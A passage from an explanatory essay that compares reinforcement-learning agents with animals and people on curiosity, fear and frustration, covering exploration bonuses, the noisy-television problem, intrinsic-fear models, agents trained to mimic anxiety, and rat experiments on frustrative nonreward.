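These formulas capture only part of what Berlyne and Loewenstein described. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* points out that most of them resemble diversive exploration, because they reward wide coverage rather than answering a particular question. Many also give more reward the more novel something is, whereas human interest falls when something is too strange.

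### Montezuma's Revenge

Pathak and colleagues tested their bonus in a maze based on the game *Doom*, with a single reward at least 270 steps from the start. Agents without the bonus never learned to reach it, while agents with the bonus always did. When the start was 350 steps away, two-thirds of the training runs with the bonus succeeded. The researchers also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward except the bonus, and it got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying early kept it from seeing anything new.

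In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and others trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. With one version of the bonus, the agents outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games, although they never received the points as reward. The researchers also removed the signal that a game was over, so dying carried no penalty. The agents still avoided dying because it sent them back to the start, where they could already predict everything, though an onlooker might easily have attributed this behavior to fear.

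The researchers suggest that this worked so well because people design games to lead a curious player onwards. It may work less well in settings that weren't designed that way, such as a warehouse or a stock exchange.

*Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game of traps, keys and locked doors, became the standard test because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The table gives average scores.

| Player | Score |
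|---|---|
| Agent with a prediction-error bonus | 400 |
| Agent with no bonus | 2,497 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Agent with random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore (2020) | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, told which features of the game matter | 1,731,645 |

Removing the random-network bonus made the agent much worse at the game. Sloman's argument about alarms requires this kind of evidence, which few of the signals in the last section have. Even with the bonus, the agent seldom saved the two keys it needed for the final doors, because the bonus for keeping them was too small to outweigh the immediate reward for using them. In another game, *Pitfall!*, the agent never found a positive reward.

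Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) surpassed these results in *First return, then explore* with Go-Explore, which doesn't reward the agent for novelty. They argued that agents with bonuses lose track of promising places, and that random moves on the way back often prevent them from returning. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It picks one, goes straight back to it (in most of their experiments by restoring a saved state of the game), and only then moves at random. A version with a little built-in knowledge of the game beat the human world record of 1.2 million. On a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf, an agent with a count bonus found no reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves with a fiftieth of the experience or less.

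ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has replaced Atari games as the test that matters. It puts an agent into puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). By December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with a special set-up (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

### The noisy television

The agent with the prediction-error bonus scored worse on *Montezuma's Revenge* than the agent with no bonus. Burda and colleagues found that it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the player's last move at random, so an agent near a doorway can't know which room it will be in next. Its prediction is often wrong, and it collects a bonus each time.

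Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a screen of random static and never leaves. Suppose an agent can visit a lock, whose mechanism it can learn, or a television that shows +1 or −1 at random. Each visit to the lock halves the agent's squared prediction error. The best possible forecast for the television is 0, which always leaves a squared error of 1.

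| Bonus | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error at the lock | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Prediction error at the television | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning progress at the lock | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| Learning progress at the television | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error soon prefers watching a television that shows random static, because its predictions of the static never improve. If the agent is instead rewarded for learning progress, the static gives it no reward, so it works on a task it can learn, such as opening a lock, until it has mastered it.

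In the large-scale study, the researchers put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal reliably. The features that Pathak and colleagues used, which ignore whatever the agent can't affect, don't prevent this problem, because the agent does affect the television but can't predict what will come on.

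A television that keeps producing new screens can still attract an agent trained with random network distillation, even though the random network always gives the same answer to the same screen. The second network hasn't learned to predict the answer for a screen the agent has never seen, so each new screen can produce a bonus. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that the television produced the highest bonuses in its maze. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with this bonus spent two to four times as long in a noisy room as an agent trained to reach a goal without a bonus. The noise reduced success only modestly, by about 11% for the agent with the bonus and 8% for the agent without it.

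Learning progress is not always used because it is hard to measure. The agent has to compare its errors before and after learning, and Burda and colleagues thought the existing methods required too much computation to use at scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new method but still describes robust exploration around noise as an open problem.

The same work was inspired by a 2021 finding that people track their own learning progress. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* states that, if learning progress drives human exploration, people should leave something once they can learn nothing more from it. Human behaviour does not fit this prediction neatly. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a version of the television for human participants.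 Participants moved through a network of images by choosing one of three disks under each image. One choice led into a group of 50 images that followed one another at random. Participants had to find a goal five times and knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. In practice, they could reach only one of the three.

People whose goal paid 2 francs kept returning to the random images, and their searches got no shorter over the last four rounds. An ideal information-seeking agent would have stopped seeking those images out. Simulated agents that sought novelty behaved much like the people. Some participants explored the random images even after finding the 4-franc goal, when there was nothing better to find. Most could draw much of the route to the goal afterwards, so they weren't simply lost.

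This doesn't show that people would sit and watch static. The random part contained recognisable pictures, and someone who had found a 2-franc goal could reasonably suspect that a better one was hidden among them. The participants who had already found the best goal provide stronger evidence, but only some of them kept exploring. Still, wasting time on noise does not in itself make a machine less like us.

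### Exploration without a bonus

Engineers wrote all of these bonuses by hand. Their usefulness shows that curiosity solves a real problem for a learning agent, but not that training would produce it unprompted. The reward searches in the last section came closer to showing that when they selected a novelty signal. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another such search, which tried out small programs for computing bonuses and found some that worked across very different tasks, although the researchers had set up the search to look for a bonus.

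Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained an agent without an exploration bonus. The agent had to choose among three levers with unknown chances of giving a reward. The chances stayed the same for 30 rounds on average, and then the agent got a new set of levers. Its memory covered many rounds, and its only reward came from the levers. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the agent scored 0.70, while Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, scored 0.61.

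Exploration is worthwhile only if the agent can use what it learns. The score fell to 0.04 when the levers changed after every round, and to −0.05 when the agent had a very short memory. In a grid world with holes and a hidden goal, the agent scored 0.67 with a long memory and 0.12 with a memory a quarter as long. On one grid, the agent spent about 9% of its steps in holes during the first three attempts and never reached the goal. From the eighth attempt on, it hardly ever fell in and sometimes reached the goal.

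The agent kept exploring the levers even when Rentschler and Roberts trained it to maximize only the current round's reward, which should have removed any reason to gather information. They think the network's estimates may vary erratically in a way that has the same effect as Thompson sampling. That method draws a plausible payout for each lever at random and pulls the lever with the highest draw, so it sometimes pulls levers whose payouts are uncertain. If they are right, some of this exploration is accidental. The grid world is better evidence of learned information-seeking, because there the score rose from 0.41 to 0.67 when later attempts counted too.

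There are two more reasons for caution. The agent was a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2, a language model, so it had already learned from human writing. It was then trained on data from random play rather than from its own exploration. An agent trained from scratch on experience it gathered itself would be a clearer test.

*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) changes the goal in a different way to produce exploration. The agent maximises the best result it can achieve over several tries. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 5, and another gives either always 0 or always 10, with equal odds. With one try, each lever is worth 5 on average. If only the better of two tries counts, pulling each lever once is worth 7.5 on average, while pulling the same lever twice is still worth 5. The agent therefore tries both levers, even without a bonus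 for novelty. In *Craftax*, a large open-ended game, an agent trained on this principle did about as well as one with a carefully tuned bonus for varied behaviour.

These agents explore because exploring earns them reward, which differs somewhat from what the lottery volunteers did. An experimenter could make a trained agent the same offer, letting it give up a few points for early news of an outcome it can't change. An agent that had learned only to gather useful information should decline. Accepting would be a much closer match to human curiosity, provided that the agent had not learned the habit from text.

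### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Language models face the lever problem too. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that when a model trains on reasoning problems, usually only the final answer earns a reward, so the model has to stumble on a whole chain of correct steps before it can learn anything. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) describes how rewarding accuracy alone also tends to make a model settle on a few familiar approaches, after which its progress stalls. To counter this, the paper adds a term to training that favours steps where the model is uncertain what to write next.

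*CDE* (2025) uses the word curiosity outright. Its bonus is higher when the model's answer was improbable by the model's own estimate:

total reward = task reward + the smaller of (α × surprise) and (size of task reward / κ)

Here surprise is the average negative log-probability of the words in the answer, α (alpha) scales it, and κ (kappa) sets the cap. With κ at 4, a correct answer worth 1 point can earn at most 0.25 extra. Without a cap, a model could score well by writing strange sentences. If a wrong answer earns 0, its cap is also 0, so only correct answers can earn a bonus for being unusual.

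The older bonuses adapt poorly to this setting. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) notes that counts are useless when there are so many possible answers, and that prediction-error and random-network bonuses need extra networks. It proposes a simpler bonus that uses the model's internal representation of each answer to encourage varied answers.

It would be misleading to read much emotion into these bonuses. A curious person is interested in something about the world. The formula in *CDE*, for example, measures how unusual the model's own words are, so a model could earn the bonus without finding out anything.

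### Can an agent explore without getting bored?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that efficient exploration need not look like human curiosity. People get bored with playing one level of a video game forever, even if the colours change slightly each time, but not with breathing. He thinks we want a steady supply of new things to learn at a level between basic activities like breathing and surface details like colour. Evolution may have given us that desire because it made our ancestors explore, but we now value novelty for its own sake.

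Yudkowsky argues that an agent can be rational without ever tiring of what it is doing and trying something else. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it would put a lot of effort into finding better methods. As the search yielded less and less, it would spend more of its time on production, repeating the best method it had found. He suggests that people may likewise tolerate more repetition as they age, because they have less time left to use anything they discover.

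One commenter doubted the essay's description of people, since many are content to keep winning the same way year after year. One could also reply that an efficient agent in a mostly unexplored world would keep exploring for a very long time, so the difference might be barely noticeable.

The experiments mostly support Yudkowsky's main point. Go-Explore beat the curious agents by returning to the same places again and again, which a person would find unbearably tedious. Rentschler and Roberts's agent explored only when there was time to use the results. People, by contrast, explore more than would maximize their reward. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* reports that people switch between options more often than trained networks do, and suggests curiosity as one reason. It also cites an experiment in which participants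 could choose a familiar option that gave a reward half the time or a new one that gave a reward a fifth of the time. They chose the new one on more than 40% of trials.

But Yudkowsky was describing an ideal optimiser, whereas trained agents are bounded. A reward for novelty can be their best available substitute for planning, as the reward searches showed. His argument shows that a capable agent needn't love novelty, but it doesn't settle how often training will produce one that does.

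Pathak and colleagues moved their *Mario* agent to a level with an obstacle it couldn't pass. Once it had learned everything before the obstacle, the bonus fell to almost nothing and its play got steadily worse, which they call "vaguely analogous to boredom". The resemblance is slight, because the agent didn't look for something better to do, as a bored person would.

### When the agent has learned its task

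A count bonus shrinks with every visit, and a learning-progress bonus disappears when there is nothing left to learn. The random-network bonus also fades, but unevenly, so it can keep driving behavior after it has stopped being useful. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it began jumping back and forth over a moving skull and walking between laser gates. They suspect that dangerous moments stayed novel because the agent had rarely survived long enough to see many of them.

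Once its training ends, an agent without memory cannot start exploring in response to a better lever that someone adds. The agent that Rentschler and Roberts trained can resume exploring without a bonus or further training, because exploration is part of its policy. It explores less once it knows a set of levers, then starts trying them out again when it gets a new set.

Language models also explore after training, if the software around them lets them remember what they have tried. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it as it went. This fits the finding that exploration depends on memory. It is weaker evidence that training by reward produces curiosity, because people have written at length about how to work out the rules of an unfamiliar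 game, and the model may have learned from that text.

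## Fear and learned avoidance

Agents trained to play Atari games with only a curiosity reward learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to scenes they could already predict. An agent penalized for each death would behave in much the same way, and so would a frightened animal. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what fear does for an animal besides keeping it alive.

### Matching the defence to the distance

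A rodent that detects a predator usually freezes, which makes it harder to notice. Once the predator makes contact, freezing is useless and the rodent bursts into vigorous movement. *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* explains this with the theory of predatory imminence, which holds that animals match their defence to how close they are to physical contact with a threat. The theory distinguishes three stages, and *Electrocortical and Physiological Correlates of Memory and Attention* adds detail about the first two.

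| Situation | What the animal does | Corresponding emotion |
|---|---|---|
| It has met threats here before, but none is present | Stays vigilant and checks for risks | Anxiety |
| It has detected a threat | Freezes, its heart slows and its attention goes to the threat | Fear |
| The threat is making contact | Bursts into movement | Panic |

A frightened animal also falls back on the few defences typical of its species and loses access to more flexible behaviour, according to *Conditional and unconditional components of aversively motivated freezing, flight and darting*. This can be a serious handicap, but it spares the animal from having to find a lifesaving response by trial and error. The psychologist Robert Bolles argued that an animal inherits the responses and only has to learn what to use them on. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) report in *Avoidance learning* that rats quickly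 learn to escape a shock by running but are much slower to learn to avoid one by moving their tails. Animals do not have to learn to avoid every danger. Mice and deer, for example, avoid the active chemicals in predators' urine even if they have never met the predator.

In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, the neuroscientist LeDoux (2022) objects to calling this machinery a fear circuit. He argues that humans inherited a defensive survival circuit, which detects threats and starts protective behaviour and bodily changes. He thinks this ability may be as old as life, but that cognitive circuits in the cortex produce fear itself. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* cites two findings in favour of separating fear from the survival circuit. How afraid people say they are often doesn't match their behaviour or bodily responses, and people with damage to the amygdala can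 still experience fear.

Other neuroscientists disagree about where the feeling comes from. Jaak Panksepp argued that circuits below the cortex produce real feelings by themselves. But *Affect before diagnosis* points out that both sides accept these circuits drive defensive behaviour. An analogue of fear in a machine would have to do the same.

### The smoke detector principle

Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the bushes. Fleeing costs it 1 unit of energy and always saves it. Staying costs nothing if the noise was harmless and 100 units if it came from a predator. If p is the probability of a predator, then

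cost of fleeing = 1

expected cost of staying = p × 100

Fleeing is the better choice whenever p × 100 is greater than 1, or when the risk exceeds 1 in 100. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 flights are false alarms, but the animal does as well by fleeing as by staying, because being caught once does as much harm as 100 flights.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, makes the same argument with an example in which fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to 10,000. People accept a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because a less sensitive one might miss a fire. Nesse uses the principle to explain why panic attacks, coughing and vomiting often seem excessive. Nesse's earlier paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, gives the example of an impala that uses 300 kilocalories to flee an attack that would do harm equivalent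 to 300,000. The impala should flee once the risk of attack reaches 1 in 1,000, and at that threshold 999 of 1,000 flights are false alarms.

The figure of 99 in 100 applies only to noises at the threshold. If half the noises that make the animal flee carry a 1% risk and the other half a 50% risk, about three-quarters of its flights are false alarms. The threshold also depends on how well fleeing works. If fleeing only halves the damage, it saves 50 units instead of 100, and the animal should flee only when the risk exceeds 1 in 50. Better hearing would let it avoid some false alarms without taking more risk.

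A plain reward maximiser ends up with the same rule. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for fleeing and 100 for being caught, and that the loudness of a noise indicates the probability p that it will be caught if it stays. With enough training, its value estimates settle near −1 for fleeing and −100 × p for staying. At a 2% risk, staying is worth −2, so the agent flees, even though 98 of 100 such flights are unnecessary. An onlooker might well call it timid. Some researchers have labelled the negative value of staying "fear", but these values explain the behaviour without that label.

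Caution alone is therefore no evidence of a fear-like state. It isn't evidence against one either, because natural selection pushed animals towards roughly the same rule, and they follow it through fear.

### What would be evidence

Wariness that lasted for a while after the agent could see that the threat had gone would be stronger evidence. An agent whose estimates depend only on what it currently observes would go back to normal at once. But a reward maximiser with a memory could also learn to stay alert if predators hunt in packs, because one sighting then makes another more likely. That would still count in favour of an analogue, since fear may persist for just this reason, but the agent might have changed only its estimate of the chance of meeting another predator.

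Wariness should also spread to similar situations. But neural networks tend to treat similar inputs alike, so an agent that avoids a red square after a loss on an orange one may only have failed to tell them apart. A harder test could be based on an experiment that Krypotos and colleagues describe. Erik Augustson and Michael Dougher taught people to sort eight symbols into two arbitrary groups, then gave them shocks after one of the symbols. When people could cancel shocks by pressing a button, they also pressed it for other symbols in the same group, although no shock had ever followed those. An experimenter could teach an agent to group two cues that look nothing alike, punish it after one, and see how it reacts to the other.

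The best evidence that an agent has an analogue of fear would be a coordinated change in its behavior, attention and learning. *The risks of unconcern* quotes a description of what happens when a threat activates a survival circuit: certain responses gain priority, other activities stop, attention narrows to what is relevant, and the animal learns and forms memories. Lowering the value of one action changes only which action the agent chooses. If a single internal quantity made an agent look around more, drop its current task and learn faster from the next loss, and if the agent froze or fled depending on how near the threat was, that would be hard to explain as ordinary caution.

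### Why avoidance outlasts the danger

In a classic experiment by Richard Solomon and colleagues, dogs learned to jump over a barrier when they heard a buzzer that preceded a shock. Repeating the buzzer without the shock normally extinguishes fear, but the dogs kept jumping at the buzzer long after the experimenters had permanently turned off the shocks.

That was hard to explain with the leading theory of the time, Orval Mowrer's, which held that fear drives avoidance and that relief from fear rewards it. On that theory, the jumping should have faded along with the fear. Martin Seligman and James Johnston later proposed that the dog expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps. Each jump confirms the second expectation but doesn't test the first, so the dog never learns that the shocks have stopped.

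A value-learning agent gets stuck in the same way. Suppose it values staying at −10 and jumping at −1, because of the effort. After the shocks stop, it keeps jumping, each jump still yields −1, and neither value changes. If the agent stays at random on 5% of trials and corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error each time, it must stay 22 times before staying looks better than jumping, which takes about 440 trials. Rodents behave somewhat like this. In data that *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* compares with a reinforcement learning model, they kept avoiding for many trials without a shock before the behaviour decayed.

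In people, avoidance can return even when fear has faded. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, showed 20 volunteers a picture of an office with a desk lamp. When the lamp turned blue, a shock followed unless the volunteer clicked a red button. As people learned that the button worked, they rated the blue lamp as less dangerous. Then the experimenters removed the button and the shocks. The danger ratings quickly returned to about their starting level, then gradually fell as no shocks came. When the button reappeared, people started clicking it again, although their fear remained low. Clicking had no drawback, so they had little reason to find out whether they still needed to.

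In a study that fits this pattern, *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, rats that had learned to avoid shocks later lost their fear of the warning signal much as other rats did. So past avoidance doesn't necessarily make a fear harder to unlearn, and the avoidance can continue even after the fear fades. All of this assumes that avoidance works. When nothing an animal does prevents the harm, it may stop trying.

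Therapists supply the missing information by combining exposure with *response prevention*. The patient faces the feared thing with every escape blocked and learns that nothing bad happens.

Even a perfect learner can get stuck avoiding something worth approaching. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016) describes a fox that keeps coming across burrows. The fox gains 1 point if it digs up a rabbit and loses 1 if it digs up a badger. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in good country and three-quarters in bad country. The fox initially considers good and bad country equally likely, and it has a 5% chance of dying at each step, so it can't gather information indefinitely.

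Each badger triples the odds that the fox is in bad country, and each rabbit cuts them to a third. Meacham and Bergstrom calculated the strategy that earns the most on average. With these numbers, the fox should dig until badgers outnumber rabbits by two, which makes the odds of bad country 9 to 1, and then never dig again. In good country, 11.1% of the foxes wrongly conclude that they are in bad country. In bad country, only 0.2% make the opposite mistake, because a fox that is too optimistic keeps digging and soon meets more badgers.

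A fox that gives up this way avoids burrows for the rest of its life because it calculated correctly from unlucky experiences. Avoidance that outlasts its cause is therefore only weak evidence of a fear-like state, in an animal or in an agent. Stronger evidence would be a lasting wariness that changes how the agent behaves generally, even where it has nothing to avoid.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied nearly the opposite problem, in which agents forget what to avoid. Their agents use a neural network to estimate values. A table stores each square's value separately, so an estimate doesn't change until the agent visits that square again. A network computes all its estimates from the same weights, so learning about one situation can change its estimates for others. Once an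 agent has become good at avoiding disasters, its recent experience no longer contains any. Its estimates for the dangerous states drift, and it walks into the disaster again. A bigger penalty doesn't help, because the agent forgets that too.

A toy game called *Adventure Seeker* demonstrates this. The player moves left or right on a slope and earns more the higher it stands, but dies if it goes over the top. The agent quickly learned to stop short of the edge, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right.

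Lipton and colleagues' remedy was a second network, the "fear model", which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. Whenever the agent dies, the program files the last few states as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe, and the fear model trains on equal numbers of each. Deaths are rare enough for the program to keep all the dangerous states, so the fear model never forgets them. Its output then lowers the value that the agent learns:

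learning target = reward + best value available in the next state − λ × predicted danger there

In *Adventure Seeker*, λ (lambda) was 40, so a predicted danger of 25% brought a penalty of 10 points, while a step could earn at most 1. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Replaying the catastrophes to the ordinary agent more often didn't help.

The timing of the fear model's warnings mattered in a second game, in which the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. On the bad runs, the model predicted danger only for the last five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to recover. On the better runs, it often gave intermediate probabilities of 10% to 50%, which left the agent time to correct. An animal that becomes vigilant before it meets a predator has a similar advantage.

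Results on Atari games were more mixed. In *Asteroids*, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less often. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross, while the ordinary agent never scored in the time allowed. In *Seaquest*, intrinsic fear raised the score, but the agent died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward the agent can lose because of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger, the agent loses at most λ × ε per step on average. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 2%, the loss is at most 0.01 per step.

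The fear model learned which states were dangerous, but Lipton and colleagues chose to include the model and to count its output as a penalty. It also affects the agent only during training. The finished agent picks actions from its value estimates alone, so deleting the fear model would not change its behavior, whereas an animal's fear affects what it does in the moment. The model does share one of fear's less obvious functions, which is to keep an animal from forgetting a rare disaster after becoming good at avoiding it. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes a later attempt to build fear into an agent as an intrinsic reward, this time with a memory of earlier encounters.

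### An agent that stays afraid

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used appraisals to produce behaviour that resembles seven mental disorders. For anxiety, the relevant appraisal was coping potential:

coping potential = 1 − (threats in view ÷ all threats)

training reward = ordinary reward − w × (1 − coping potential)

If two of four threats are in view, coping potential is 0.5. If w is 0.3, the agent loses 0.15 points on that step.

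Appraisal theorists use "coping" to mean whether someone can change a situation or bear it. Prasad's formula is much simpler and only counts visible hazards, so an agent with a clear escape route gets the same score as a trapped agent that sees the same number of hazards. Calling this score "coping" is an example of what McDermott called a wishful mnemonic, a name that describes what a programmer hopes the code does.

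The agents could choose between two equally distant goals. The better one lay at the end of a corridor lined with lava, and the other, worth 15% as much, had an open approach. Without the penalty, agents chose the risky goal 73% of the time. That share fell to 43% when Prasad set w to 0.01, 20% at 0.03, 10% at 0.1 and zero at 0.3. The agents kept reaching the safe goal, so they could still do the task.

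To test whether any penalty of that size would have made the agents timid, Prasad scrambled the penalty in three ways that kept its size and frequency the same. In one, the program shuffled the appraisals among situations, so an agent might lose points for lava that wasn't there. In another, random numbers replaced the appraisals. In the third, the penalty depended on a different appraisal. Agents with the real penalty always avoided the risky route and stayed at an average distance of 6.64 from the lava, while those with scrambled penalties avoided the route at most 20% of the time and stayed at an average distance between 3.0 and 3.5.

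These controls show that the penalty has to depend on the hazards, but not that it has to involve an appraisal. Another of Prasad's experiments suggests that an appraisal isn't necessary. Agents meant to model post-traumatic stress simply lost points whenever they stepped on one tile on the short route to their goal, and they too came to avoid that tile.

Prasad then removed the penalty from the most anxious agents and kept training them. Nothing now discouraged them from taking the corridor to the better goal, but on average they chose that goal only 20% of the time. The average comes from just five runs and has a margin of error of 39 percentage points. One would get these figures if one agent had gone back to the risky goal for good and the other four had never tried it again. The post-traumatic agents gave the same result. As with Solomon's dogs, the safe route kept working, so the agents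 never learned that the penalty was gone.

Prasad first tried to help the agents recover by offering extra reward for reaching the risky route, but this failed because they never went there to collect it. He then penalised the safe route, as a therapist might block a patient's usual escape, and slowly reduced the penalty to zero. When he later tested the agents with no penalty on either route, the anxious ones chose the risky goal 93% of the time over 15 runs, and the post-traumatic ones took the short route 90% of the time over 10 runs.

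| Finding | Did Prasad write it into the reward? |
|---|---|
| Agents avoid the lava corridor | Yes, since every threat in view cost points |
| A larger penalty produces more avoidance | Yes |
| "Manic" agents seek out lava | Yes, by penalising them when few threats were in view |
| Avoidance continues after the penalty ends | No, it follows from never trying the corridor |
| Agents enter the corridor during exposure | Yes, through the penalty on the safe route |
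| They keep using it afterwards | Only in that the risky goal was always worth more |

The anxious and manic agents trained on opposite penalties, so we should expect them to behave in opposite ways. Prasad nevertheless lists this contrast among the results that nobody programmed in.

The lasting avoidance is a real finding about how these agents learn, and engineers should expect that removing a penalty from training may not remove the caution it taught. The avoidance is much weaker as evidence of fear. Prasad's "impulsive" agents learned to take a small reward nearby over a larger one further away, and they also kept doing so after he removed the cause, although they had nothing to be afraid of. In both cases, the agent's policy works well enough that it never tries the alternative.

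There is also little sign of a coordinated change. The anxious agents almost never froze. Prasad compared each group's internal features with those of healthy agents, on a scale where 1 means a match. The anxious agents were closest, at 0.87, while agents that compulsively checked a location scored 0.56. This is roughly what one would expect if the anxious agents had mostly learned to take a different route. In a three-dimensional world, the anxiety penalty had no visible effect, because even agents without it always took the safe route. A useful test would be to put the anxious agents in a maze with no lava but an unfamiliar hazard, to see whether they are any more careful there than healthy ones.

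### Hinton's robot

In *Godfather of AI* (2025), an interview on The Diary Of A CEO, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton imagines a small battle robot that sees a much more powerful one. He says it would be useful for the small robot to get scared. It would have the cognitive reactions that people have, deciding to get away and concentrating on that without being distracted, but not the bodily ones. Hinton thinks it would be odd to call this a simulation, and says that "the little robot got scared and ran away".

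Running away is very weak evidence of fear, since a plain reward maximiser would also retreat from a much stronger opponent. The narrowing of attention is better evidence because it changes how the robot processes everything else, and Hinton is right that it doesn't require adrenaline. If a robot did everything he describes, there would be a good case that it had an analogue of fear. That wouldn't settle whether it was "really having those emotions", as he puts it. LeDoux distinguishes defensive reactions from the feeling of fear, so finding the whole reaction in a machine wouldn't show that it feels afraid.

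Hinton also expects that people "will build in things" to make robots behave like this. A built-in reaction could serve the same function as fear, but like any hand-written alarm, it wouldn't show what training produces. Engineers would have to test that by training the small robot only on the outcomes of its fights, removing the big robot, and then giving the small one a routine job in another room. If the small robot worked less steadily for a while, startled at smaller noises and stayed near the door, Hinton's description would begin to fit.

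## Frustration and helplessness

Frustration is the response to an expected reward that fails to come. An animal that finds no food where it has never found any has no reason to be frustrated. In *Frustrative nonreward*, Green, Leibenluft and colleagues (2026) say that a reward can also cause frustration by coming late, being smaller than expected or staying out of reach. They describe a 1928 experiment in which monkeys that expected a banana found lettuce instead. The monkeys normally accepted lettuce, but this time they rejected it and behaved aggressively towards the experimenter.

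When an action stops producing an expected reward, frustrated animals often do it harder at first, as people do with the buttons of a television remote that has stopped working. Negative prediction error alone doesn't explain this. In a reinforcement learning agent, a missed reward produces that error, which lowers the agent's estimate of the action's value and so should make the agent less likely to repeat it.

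### Trying harder

In 1952 the psychologist Abram Amsel and a colleague trained rats to run down an alley to a box of food, then down a second alley to another box. Sometimes the first box was empty, and the rats then ran down the second alley faster than they did after finding food. Amsel concluded that frustration adds to an animal's motivation and energises whatever it does next.

However, rats might also slow down because they have just eaten, which would produce the same difference without frustration. *Avian Emotions* calls this a major problem in interpreting the result. Green and colleagues describe experiments that address it. In some, researchers balanced rewards and omissions, and made certain omissions surprising by first signalling that food was coming. The rats still sped up. In a version with levers, rats responded faster after an omission than after a reward if the next part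 of the trial began within two seconds. With a gap of 20 seconds the difference disappeared, partly because the rats had slowed down after omissions and partly because they had sped up after rewards. So frustration and slowing after eating both contributed to the difference, at least in that experiment.

Rats also hold a lever down for longer when pressing it stops producing a reward. In *Bar press durations as a reliable and robust measure*, rats first earned sugar or fentanyl for every five presses. When the rewards stopped, all but two of the rats held the lever longer than before. In another experiment that Green and colleagues describe, rats whose reward fell from four pellets to one held the lever longer than rats that had only ever earned one. Both groups were now getting the same amount of food, so the difference came from what they had learned to expect.

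The psychologist Paul Wong proposed that frustration has three stages. An animal first tries harder at what it was doing, then looks for another way to get the reward, and finally gives up or switches to a different goal. The first stage is useful when more effort would work, as with a stiff lever. The later stages keep the animal from working indefinitely at an empty feeder.

### Where rats and value learners differ

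A simple value learner, such as the grid program, goes straight to something like the last stage. The table compares it with rats in three situations.

| Situation | Rats | Simple value learner |
|---|---|---|
| Expected food is missing | Run faster or hold the lever longer | Values the action less |
| A lever's payout falls from 12 pellets to 2 | Come to prefer a lever that always paid 2 | Never prefers the other lever |
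| Food stops after coming only some of the time | Persist longer than rats that always got food | Gives up sooner than if it had always got food |

In the second situation, suppose the learner corrects its estimates by half the error each time. Its estimate for the reduced lever falls from 12 to 7, then to 4.5 and 3.25. It approaches 2 but never drops below it, while the estimate for the other lever stays at 2. The rats' preference for the other lever therefore needs another explanation. Frustration may have made the disappointing lever seem worse than its payout justified, though Green and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear. An agent that expected a falling payout to keep falling would also switch.

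The third situation is the partial reinforcement extinction effect, the well-known finding that rats and people persist longer after rewards stop if those rewards were unreliable. A learner that estimates the value of pressing from past rewards can do the opposite. Suppose food is worth 10 points and pressing takes 1 point of effort. A learner that always got food values pressing at 10, and four failures in a row bring the estimate below 1, where pressing is no longer worth the effort. A learner that got food half the time values pressing at about 5, so three failures are enough.

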